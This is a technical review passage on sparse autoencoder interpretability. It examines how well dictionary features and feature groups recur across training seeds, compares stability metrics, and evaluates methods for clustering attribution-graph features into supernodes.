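In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the decoder vectors and once using the encoder vectors. Their criterion was strict, counting a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30% of features passed. For the smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features in each dictionary, 42% passed.

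Most features either had a close counterpart in another run or were paired with something largely unrelated. The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as researchers trained more dictionaries. With nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this decline levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would stay unique to their run even with many more dictionaries.

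A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still be meaningful. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Using the feature's description, a language model could tell active from inactive text 86.5% of the time. The feature's partner in the other dictionary had a cosine of about 0.10 with it and was described as responding to single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the other dictionary might never have learned that a direction for these citations existed.

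Leask and colleagues had earlier found that more than 90% of features in GPT-2 dictionaries were shared between seeds. Their dictionaries were smaller and were trained with a sparsity penalty, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest strengths. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell when they enlarged the dictionary or let more features be active at once, and rose when they trained longer or used a sparsity penalty.

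They also report a problem with Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's researchers told them that every dictionary in it started from the same seed. If features in neighbouring layers match, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Two runs can't show whether a missing feature is nearly always missing or was missing only that time. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They took one dictionary as the reference and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing as

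p̂ = (number of other dictionaries with a decoder vector at a cosine of 0.7 or more) / 95

The mean was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Many came back in nearly every run, and a smaller number in almost none. The team call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 dictionaries) and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than 4). One of their tables lists 52.2% of features as stable and 9.8% as unstable. Another lists 44.7% and 8.0% for what appears to be the same setting, so these shares are approximate.

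Stable features contribute much more to the reconstruction than unstable ones. They were also active more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18%, so the researchers deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still made the reconstruction only slightly worse. When the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, deleting the unstable features also harmed its next-token predictions less than deleting the stable ones did.

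Descriptions of unstable features also tend to concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while those of stable features more often concern phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" or words related to peace. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Given 100 labelled descriptions as examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new features from their descriptions alone. A group of spelling features is therefore more likely to lose its members in another run than a group of phrase features.

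As the team increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The team also trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features from this network were stable, but many still had descriptions that scored well. Testing repeatability therefore reveals a difference between the two networks that description scores can miss.

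### A region can recur when its features don't

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features have anything in common across runs. They first measured how many dimensions the vectors fill, using the effective rank:

ER = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

Each σ is a singular value, which measures how far the set of vectors extends along one of its main directions. Vectors spread equally over ten directions have an effective rank of 10. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Equally large sets of stable features had an effective rank of roughly 620, or about 80%.

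They next found that the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for nearly as much of the variance in another run's unstable features as in the first run's. Some overlap is inevitable, since 450 random directions out of 768 would account for about 59% of the variance of any set of vectors. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable vectors in one dictionary worked nearly as well on another, which the number of directions alone wouldn't explain. The unstable features seem to lie in a recognisable part of the space, which each run divides up differently.

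To test whether this could happen, the team built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many sets of vectors can describe data in a plane about equally well, just as many pairs of axes can describe positions on a map. The seed can therefore determine which set a run learns.

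This is probably only part of the explanation. Four evenly spaced vectors are enough to put every direction in a plane within 45° of one of them, a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. If each run had covered the plane evenly, the features would nearly always have had a match, however each run had rotated them. The autoencoders probably also mixed in directions from outside the plane, or covered it unevenly.

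The same geometry shows how vectors can pass a cosine threshold of 0.7 even when their meanings have changed. If one run learns seven weekday vectors evenly spaced on a flat circle, and a second run learns the same circle turned by half a step, each new vector is midway between two old ones and has a cosine of 0.90 with both. All seven count as matched, although "Monday" has become a mixture of Monday and Tuesday. The second run has found the same plane but divided it differently.

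Comparing lists of members may therefore be the wrong way to check whether a group has come back. A researcher can instead record the space the members span and check how much of each vector in the new group lies inside it. The results for GPT-2 don't yet show that this would work for small groups. The unstable region contains roughly 1,600 features spread over hundreds of dimensions, and a region of that size could recur even if the smaller spaces inside it, such as one for weekdays, did not. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

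They built a new dictionary from the recurring features by pooling the original dictionaries, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and training the result briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. Some features became less repeatable during the extra training, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

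Because similarity is not transitive, the features that remain after removing duplicates can depend on the order in which they are processed. The procedure goes through the features in order and keeps each one unless it has a cosine of at least 0.7 with a feature already kept. If the earlier examples arrive in the order "blue", "blue square", "square", it keeps "blue" and "square". If "blue square" comes first, it keeps only "blue square". Two researchers could therefore pool the same dictionaries in different orders and end up with different features.

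### Features with close neighbours come back more often

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds, and a feature was stable if it had a match in both other runs. About 64% of features were stable when up to 64 could be active at once, about 56% when the limit was 128, and 3.4% when it was 256. Most features never became active with the 256 limit, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

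The best single predictor of whether a feature is stable was what the team calls neighbour crowding, the mean cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. If we pick one stable and one unstable feature at random, the stable one has the higher crowding 81.6% of the time. If we instead predict which one is stable from how often each is active, we are right only 61% of the time. Combining all six statistics that the team tried gives the right answer 86.9% of the time.

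The researchers had expected isolated features to come back more often than those in crowded regions. They thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region seemed to leave room for different choices. However, some matches in crowded regions could be false. Another run will also have many vectors there, so a feature may pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. The researchers tested this by checking whether matched features are active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. Most matched features therefore seem to be the same feature.

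This is good news for grouping by cosine, because the features most likely to have links above a threshold are also the most likely to recur. The links themselves are less reassuring, because features with close decoder vectors usually weren't active on the same tokens. The median correlation between a feature's activity and that of its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was at most 0.03. That would be expected of features for two different days of the week, but not of two features that supposedly do the same job.

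Lim and colleagues' result could hold in the same dictionary as Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features are packed into fewer dimensions, although the two seem to conflict. A large set of vectors can occupy fewer dimensions overall while each vector still has few close neighbours. About 1,600 vectors in 450 dimensions have plenty of room to stay far apart.

### Why the published figures aren't comparable

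Song and colleagues argue for a measure that needs no threshold. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching:

PW-MCC = (1/m) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where m is the number of features in each dictionary, the sum runs over the matched pairs, and the maximum is over all possible one-to-one matchings. TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This isn't the same as 80% of features recurring. If every pair had a cosine of 0.65, the score would be 0.65 and no feature would pass a threshold of 0.7. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half 0.3, the score would again be 0.65, but half the features would pass.

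The average also depends on how many rare features a dictionary contains. In Song and colleagues' data, the rarest features had a mean cosine of 0.51 with their partners, and the most common had 0.96. Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent than those trained with a standard sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. This may be partly because Song and colleagues' standard dictionaries had more features that were hardly ever active, which pulled the average down. They also chose the settings that gave each type of autoencoder its highest PW-MCC, but neither fact fully explains the reversal.

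Leaving out inactive features can change a result just as much. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights. Among features that remained usable, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty made about 90% of the features collapse. In the dictionaries with 40 active features, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained usable. About 600 features therefore recurred with the penalty (35% of 1,699), compared with about 330 without it (2% of 16,384). By this rough calculation, the number of recurring features slightly less than doubled, while the percentage rose more than tenfold. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from shrinking the dictionary to a suitable size, and that a small dictionary without the penalty might do as well.

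Jedryszek and Crook's result without the penalty is also far from Lim and colleagues' result, though both used layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The stricter criterion explains only part of the gap, because fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features passed even a simple threshold of 0.7 on decoder vectors. The dictionaries also differed in size and training.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of only 15 features on whole sentences of a reasoning model's output. They used the features as categories of reasoning steps, such as applying a known formula. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the features matched at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. However, they also found that different features within the same dictionary had cosine similarities consistently near 1 in the configurations they tried. If that also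 holds for this dictionary, almost any two features would pass the threshold, and the match rate would be little evidence that the same features came back. Pairing features at random and counting how many pass would show whether this is a problem.

| Study | Model and number of features | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | same partner for encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7, two seeds | 30% |
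| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | decoder match in at least 95% of the other runs | 45–52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | average cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | encoder and decoder match, three seeds, usable features only | under 2%, or 35% with the weight penalty |
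| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, 15 | one-to-one match at 0.7, average over pairs of five runs | 93.3% |

The number of runs also matters. A feature with a 90% chance of appearing in any given run would pass a test with two seeds 90% of the time and a test that requires a match in both of two other runs 81% of the time. It would almost always fail in a very large study that requires a match in 95% of runs. Even the highest of these rates may be optimistic, because several of the studies, including the one with 96 dictionaries, gave every run the same text in the same order, which a researcher repeating an analysis from scratch would normally change too.

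### Larger dictionaries and different methods

Repeating the analysis with a different dictionary size is a more demanding test. Larger dictionaries split and combine features, so a feature can lack a match even though the larger dictionary covers the same content. The match rate also depends on which dictionary's features are counted. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that about 70% of the vectors in dictionaries of 4,096 features recurred in every larger one. But a one-to-one matching with a dictionary of 131,072 features would leave at least about 97% of the larger dictionary's features unmatched.

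Dictionary size also affects how well two seeds agree, but not always in the direction Paulo and Belrose found. Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features. With the larger dictionary, the stable share fell from 68% to 51% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, as expected from Paulo and Belrose's result, but rose from 42% to 63% in layer 4 of Pythia-160M. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. A rate measured at one size and layer therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate at another.

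A group would be more convincing if a method that doesn't use sparse autoencoders found it too. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens by their susceptibilities, which estimate how each part of a model would respond if a given token appeared slightly more often in a given context. They calculated these for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They then searched for sets with low conductance, which is roughly

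conductance = links leaving the set / all links of its members

A set with low conductance has many links inside it and few to the outside. The search found 510 clusters. One contained variable names that follow a multiplication sign, and others separated the asterisk used for multiplication from the asterisk used for formatting.

The team then looked in published dictionaries for the larger Pythia-70M for features that were unusually active on the tokens of one cluster and not on those of others. They found such a feature for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). This is encouraging because both the model and the method were different, but the team warn against reading too much into the figure. Their method puts each token in exactly one cluster, while several features are normally active on a token at once. It also grouped tokens, not features, so a match shows that one feature responds to a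 similar set of tokens, not that a group of features is correct.

Gordon and colleagues also tested the clusters from their small model on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters had conductances well below 1 in all of these models, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. But when they ran the search from scratch on larger models, it found only 241 to 358 clusters. A group can therefore still have low conductance in a new model even if a new search doesn't find it.

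### Measuring whether groups come back

We can't infer how often groups recur from how often their features do. If each of seven weekday features independently had a 75% chance of recurring, all seven would recur in only 13% of new runs. But a run with six of them, or with an extra feature for "yesterday", might still have a good weekday group. The groups could also change even if every feature recurred.

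The second case is easy to overlook. Features can match across two dictionaries even when the links between them don't. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.9 with its counterpart in another dictionary. By the triangle inequality for angles, the cosine between the counterparts can be anywhere from −0.26 to almost 1. Both features count as matched, but if a link requires a cosine above 0.5, the link between them could disappear. When groups are connected components, losing one link can split a group.

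The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same items. It counts the pairs of items that are together in both groupings and corrects for chance:

ARI = (B − E) / (M − E), with E = P₁P₂ / N and M = (P₁ + P₂) / 2

P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second groupings put together, B is the number that both put together, and N is the total number of pairs. E is the value of B we would expect if we shuffled the members but kept the group sizes. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

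Cluster-wise Jaccard stability scores each original group separately. It takes the group's highest Jaccard index with any group in each repeat, then averages these values over many repeats.

Take twelve invented features. The first analysis groups the seven weekdays, the colours "blue", "red" and "green", and the shapes "square" and "circle". The repeat finds the same weekday group, but puts "red" and "green" with "circle", and "blue" with "square". Each analysis puts 21 + 3 + 1 = 25 of the 66 pairs together. They agree on 22 of these, the 21 weekday pairs plus "red" and "green". Chance would give 25 × 25 / 66, or about 9.5, so

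ARI = (22 − 9.5) / (25 − 9.5) = 0.81

This looks like good agreement. The separate scores are less reassuring:

| Original group | Best match in the repeat | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| seven weekdays | the same seven | 1 |
| blue, red, green | red, green, circle | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| square, circle | blue, square | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Only one of the three groups came back intact. The adjusted Rand index is still high because it counts pairs, and a group of seven contains 21 pairs while a group of two contains one, so large groups affect it most. A dictionary with one very large connected component could score well even if all of its small groups changed. The separate scores are more useful to anyone who wants to name a particular group.

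Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, Lim and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook don't report either measure for groups of features. Engels and colleagues kept the features fixed in their threshold test for the weekday group, as did Li and colleagues when they compared activity groups with cosine groups, so these tests can't show whether the same groups would come back with a new seed.

These measures are hard to apply to two dictionaries because they require both groupings to contain the same items. A researcher could keep only the features that have a match, but at the match rate for Llama 3 8B, this would discard 70% of them, including all those that didn't recur, and inflate the score. Another option is to group tokens by the feature group most active on them. Both measures then apply directly because the tokens are the same in every run, and features without a match still affect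 the score.

### A stable grouping can still be wrong

Features can be accurate even when runs agree poorly. In one test, Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 features on artificial data built from 80 known features. The learned features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the known features but only 0.77 with those from other runs. A dictionary with more features than the data needs can contain several good versions of the same feature, and different runs can learn different versions.

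Good agreement between repeats can be just as misleading. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) studies methods that choose the grouping with the lowest value of an objective function, as k-means tries to do. It calls a method stable if different samples from the same source give nearly the same groups, and proves that with enough data, stability depends on whether only one grouping has the lowest value. If only one does, the method finds it every time, whether or not it corresponds to real clusters. If several are tied because the data are symmetrical, which one the method finds depends on small differences between samples.

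Suppose k-means has to make two groups from three equally large, tight clumps of points. If the clumps are at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, it joins the first two every time. If they are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, joining any two is equally good, so the result changes from sample to sample. Two is the wrong number of groups in both cases, but the first result is stable. Splitting evenly spaced weekdays on a circle into two groups would be unstable for the same reason as the triangle, even though the circle as a whole is real.

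The proof assumes that the method always finds the global minimum of its objective, but k-means and autoencoder training can stop at a worse solution. Groups may also change between runs for this reason, which makes instability harder to interpret. It doesn't make stability any better as evidence that the groups are correct.

A sparse autoencoder can repeat an error in every run because the sparsity penalty favours it whatever the seed. If the penalty leads every run to learn a "blue square" feature, connected components at a threshold of 0.7 will return the same false cluster each time, with a perfect stability score. Feature absorption can recur for the same reason. To expose such errors, a researcher has to change the conditions that produce them, for example by training a dictionary too small for a separate "blue square" feature.

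## Do features grouped as one unit do the same job in the model?

A group can appear in every run and still contain features that do different things. This matters most when researchers try to explain how a model reached an answer, because they represent a whole group as a single step in the computation.

### From a thousand features to a readable diagram

An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on a given prompt. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of each active feature and input token on the other features and on the logits, the scores a language model converts into next-token probabilities. The features usually come from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the output of a layer's block of neurons from the block's input. *Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 paper that introduced the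 method, replaced these blocks with a transcoder and traced the computation in the resulting "replacement model".

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model can answer "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, counted 1,182 features in Gemma 2 2B's attribution graph for this prompt after dropping the least influential ones. A graph of that size is too large to follow easily, so researchers merge features that seem to play the same role, such as those for Texas, into one node called a supernode. A hand-made version of the Dallas graph has only 21 features, in five supernodes.

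To group features by hand, researchers read the passages on which each feature is most active and check which output tokens it promotes or suppresses. This can take one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Some features respond to several unrelated things. Birardi and Paulo report that the researchers who developed attribution graphs kept such features in a supernode because one of their meanings fitted the prompt. A supernode is therefore a claim about what features do on one prompt or a few similar ones, and the same features needn't belong together on other prompts.

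Grouping features that do different jobs can hide part of the computation. Suppose one feature raises the logit for "Austin" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. If we put both in one supernode and add their effects, the supernode seems to have no influence on the answer.

### Grouping features by their causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping in *ADAG*, using a similarity measure based on what features do. They used individual neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as features, though the method also works with transcoder features.

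For each neuron in a graph, they calculate an attribution profile, which consists of two lists. The input list gives the share of the neuron's activation that came from each token of the prompt. The output list gives the neuron's contribution to the logit of each likely next token, by default the top five. The contribution to a logit y is

m · ∂y/∂m

where m is the neuron's activation and the derivative is the change in y for each unit of change in m. The product estimates how much the logit would fall if the neuron were inactive. It is only an estimate, because the calculation treats the model as linear around one prompt.

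The two lists cover influences that researchers miss when they look only at the text around a feature's activation. In a test on ordinary web text, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, Arora and colleagues take the cosine p between their input lists and the cosine q between their output lists. They set negative values to zero and combine the two with the harmonic mean:

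s = 2pq / (p + q)

The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18 and the ordinary mean is 0.5. If the two neurons respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, q and s are both zero. The researchers then average s over all prompts in which both neurons appear in the graph.

The last step is spectral clustering. The researchers chose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for a set of questions about state capitals.

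This measure compares features by what matters for a circuit diagram, but it isn't transitive. Suppose three neurons have identical output lists. One gets all its activation from "Dallas", another gets all its activation from "state", and the third gets equal amounts from both. The third has a similarity of 0.83 with each of the others, but the first two have a similarity of 0 with each other.

The measure also gives a similarity of 0 to neurons that never appear in the same graph, so two neurons that do the same job on different prompts would look unrelated. Feature absorption can cause a similar problem when we count how often features are active together, making two related features look unrelated.

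### What does a silhouette score of 0.19 mean?

Arora and colleagues judged the clusters by three criteria. One is the silhouette score, which compares a neuron's mean distance a from the other members of its own cluster with its mean distance b from the members of the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A clustering's score is the average of its neurons' scores. It approaches 1 when neurons are much closer to their own cluster than to any other, is 0 when they are equally close to two clusters, and is negative when they are closer to another cluster than to their own.

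Another criterion is the share of pairs within a cluster whose effects on the output oppose each other. The last is the variation in cluster size, measured as the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. The table gives the results for the chosen method and three of the alternatives, with 16 and then 64 clusters.

| Method | Silhouette | Opposing pairs | Variation in size |
|---|---|---|---|
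| Harmonic mean, spectral clustering (chosen) | 0.07, 0.19 | 0.1%, 0.0% | 0.34, 0.39 |
| Ordinary mean, another form of spectral clustering | 0.09, 0.27 | 0.5%, 5.2% | 1.79, 2.04 |
| K-means on the joined lists | −0.06, 0.02 | 14.4%, 10.3% | 2.97, 4.16 |
| Spectral clustering on the joined lists | −0.17, −0.18 | 20.2%, 22.5% | 3.81, 7.12 |

The chosen method is clearly better than k-means, but its silhouette scores are low. A score of 0.19 means that a typical neuron is about 81% as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster. If distance is one minus the cosine, a neuron with an average similarity of about 0.6 to its own cluster and 0.5 to the nearest other would get this score, as would one with similarities of 0.19 and 0. With 16 clusters, the figure is about 93%. These values suggest that most cluster boundaries don't fall at clear gaps between neurons. The average could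 still hide a few compact clusters among many loose ones, and scoring each cluster separately would show whether "Dallas Texas", for example, is compact.

The low share of opposing pairs is weaker evidence than it seems that grouped neurons do the same job. The harmonic mean gives neurons with opposite effects a similarity of zero, so grouping by it was almost certain to produce few opposing pairs. A pair also counts as opposing only if the two neurons have opposite effects on every candidate token. Two neurons that both promote "Texas" wouldn't count, even if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it.

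Spectral clustering on the joined lists put nearly all the neurons in one cluster, which is a familiar problem. Its variation in cluster size was 3.81, and the variation would be about 3.9 if one of 16 clusters contained nearly all the neurons. The method in the second row had the highest silhouette score with 64 clusters, but Arora and colleagues chose one with more evenly sized clusters and fewer opposing pairs instead. Their choice is reasonable for a diagram that people have to read, but it doesn't make the clusters more distinct in the model.

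### Switching off whole clusters

Arora and colleagues then set the activations of all neurons in a cluster to zero and recorded how the model's answer changed. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. We would expect these kinds of mistakes if the model still had the information that the answer is a place but had lost some of the information about which state.

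Switching off "capital city first token" instead made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, as if the model had computed the state but not its capital. Only three of the 25 clusters listed for this prompt lowered "Austin" below 94% when switched off. The two steps of the computation therefore seem to depend on different clusters, which is good evidence that the division into clusters isn't arbitrary.

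The results for other states are less clear. On the question whose answer is Sacramento, switching off "Los Angeles California" left that answer at 89.1%, only slightly below the 93.4% after switching off "Iowa Cedar Rapids". The appendix also calls the California cluster "state tokens" and describes it as promoting the names of many states.

A cluster can also have a large effect that its name doesn't suggest. In Qwen3 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, switching off the cluster named "Sacramento S-capitals" lowered the probability of "Austin" on the Dallas prompt from nearly 100% to 1.0%. Arora and colleagues describe it as a broad capitals cluster.

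In their study of medical-advice prompts, they call one cluster of 51 neurons "urgent medication reminders" in a table and "medical pronouns" in the text. Switching the cluster off eliminated the kind of answer they were studying, but they attribute this to the cluster's general role in following instructions. If they are right, the intervention showed that the model relies on the cluster, but neither name describes what the cluster does.

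### Three other ways to group the same kind of graph

Other researchers have automated the grouping, each with a different measure of similarity. Patel and colleagues compare written descriptions, and Birardi and Paulo compare how features respond to a few specially written prompts. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares the contexts in which features are most active.

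| Study | What makes two features similar | Main check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | similar causes and similar effects on the output | switch off a whole cluster | "Austin" falls from 96.5% to 52.7% |
| Patel and colleagues | a language model assigns their descriptions to the same concept | look for a supernode for the intermediate state or country | found on 97 of 100 prompts |
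| Birardi and Paulo | same role and same name on test prompts | exchange one state's groups for another's | the answer changes as intended for 72.8% of pairs |
| Cao and colleagues | active in similar contexts | a language model picks out members from a caption | scores of 0.60 to 0.74 |

For each feature, Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, five passages and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini described each feature and then sorted the descriptions into supernodes. The procedure doesn't use a feature's location in the network or its influence on other features, so it provides no direct evidence that the members of a supernode do the same job. The researchers did test the supernodes for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their strength raised it.

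Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic supernodes with supernodes made by people. When a language model had to pick out the one member among ten feature descriptions, it was right 80.8% of the time for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 66.6% for the human groups. But this test favoured the automatic groups, because Patel and colleagues had used descriptions to form them. When the model had to recognise passages that activate the members, the two kinds of group scored almost the same, 81.7% and 81.8%.

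The same procedure put 60.2% of transcoder features into supernodes, but only 21.6% of neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clear concept. But the percentages exaggerate the difference, because the neuron graphs contained about 148 neurons each and the transcoder graphs about 45 features. The procedure grouped more neurons per graph (32.1) than transcoder features (26.8). The larger graphs presumably included more neurons with little influence on the answer, which it was reasonable to leave out. Some neuron graphs did lack an important supernode, such as one for Vermont in a question about its capital.

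Addition was a harder test. Earlier research had found that models add numbers along two paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes in Patel and colleagues' addition graphs had names that referred to any such mechanism. Most referred to particular digits or to numbers in general. Yet a language model could pick out members from their descriptions 87% of the time, so a group can be coherent and easy to recognise without explaining how the model works.

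Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by cause and effect and had more success on addition problems. One of their 256 clusters was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140, and another when the sum was even. They used a different model, and neurons instead of transcoder features, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the result is consistent with short descriptions leaving out how a feature contributes to the answer.

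### Rules instead of similarities

Birardi and Paulo assign each feature a role and a name using fixed rules rather than pairwise similarity. Before applying the rules to a graph, they have a language model write four or five related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and record which token activates each feature most. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is" in the original prompt. On the related prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules classified it as a feature that makes the model say "capital".

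Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Sharing both is an equivalence relation, so the groups can't overlap or form chains. But the rules assign roles using thresholds, so the groups still depend on where those thresholds are set. One rule requires a feature to peak on the same token in at least 80% of the prompts, and a feature at 79% may get a different role. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on trial cases and say they haven't measured how much the groups depend on those values.

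The researchers tested the groups by swapping one entity for another. To change an answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul, for instance, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota. The swaps worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of US states. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer worked for 0.7%, and sets of the most influential features for 4.2%. For each pair, the researchers tried several combinations of groups and several strengths and kept the best result, so 72.8% is a best case. They did the same for the random sets, so the search doesn't explain the large difference between the two. Success varied by subject, from 77.8% for fictional characters and their authors to 18.9% for paintings and their painters.

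### Comparing whole sets of contexts

Cao and colleagues represent a feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by the strength of the activation. Each token has a position in a high-dimensional space, given by the model's activations across all layers. The distance between two features is the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to turn one weighted set of points into the other:

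D = min Σ πₚq · Cₚq

Here Cₚq is the distance between token p of one feature and token q of the other, and πₚq is the weight moved between them. If one hypothetical feature has half its weight at 0 and half at 1 on a line, and another has half at 0.1 and half at 1.1, the Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1. The two features share no tokens, so their Jaccard index is 0, but their small Wasserstein distance reflects that they are active in nearly the same contexts.

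To test the groups, Cao and colleagues had a language model write a caption based on half of a group's members. They then mixed the other half with features from other groups and asked the model to pick out the members. This is harder than Patel and colleagues' test, which mixes members with features that belong to no group. With 50 features in five groups, the method scored 0.60 for Gemma 2 2B, and decoder cosine scored 0.52. For GPT-2 both scored 0.69, so the method's advantage depends on which model is studied.

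Grouping by estimated causal influence had the lowest score in three of the four comparisons. This isn't necessarily evidence against the work of Arora and colleagues, who use a different measure. The test also gives higher scores to groups that a caption can describe, and features with the same effect on the output may be active in very different texts, which would make them harder to describe in one caption.

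Cao and colleagues also prove that a feature goes into the right group if the error in estimating its distribution is small enough. The error must be less than half the difference between the feature's true distance from the centre of its own group and its true distance from the next nearest centre. Otherwise the feature may go into the wrong group, and they recommend leaving such features ungrouped or marking them as uncertain. The low silhouette scores suggest that many neurons in Arora and colleagues' clusters could be too close to a boundary to group reliably.

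### What an intervention on a whole group can prove

If switching off a group changes the model's answer, the group contains something the model uses, but many different groups would pass this test. Birardi and Paulo found that in three of their four subjects, random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. Lowering the probability of the correct answer is therefore weak evidence by itself. Steering the model to a particular new answer is much harder, and the random sets almost never did it for US states.

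Even a successful exchange doesn't show that every member of a group belongs in it. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer from each of 49 other capitals to Austin. They succeeded 40 times with the automatic groups for Dallas and 38 times with the hand-made ones. The automatic graph contains 458 grouped features, and the hand-made graph contains 21. Not all of these features took part in the exchanges, but two very different sets of members gave almost the same result. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the additional features do the same job, contribute a little, or do nothing.

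The Dallas result from Arora and colleagues leaves the same question open. The probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, which works out to a drop of about 3.2 in log-odds. The table shows three invented groups of four features each, with the change in log-odds from switching off each feature alone. For simplicity, it assumes the effects add up.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Whole group |
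|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| One feature does everything | −3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Opposing effects | −2.4 | −2.4 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −3.2 |

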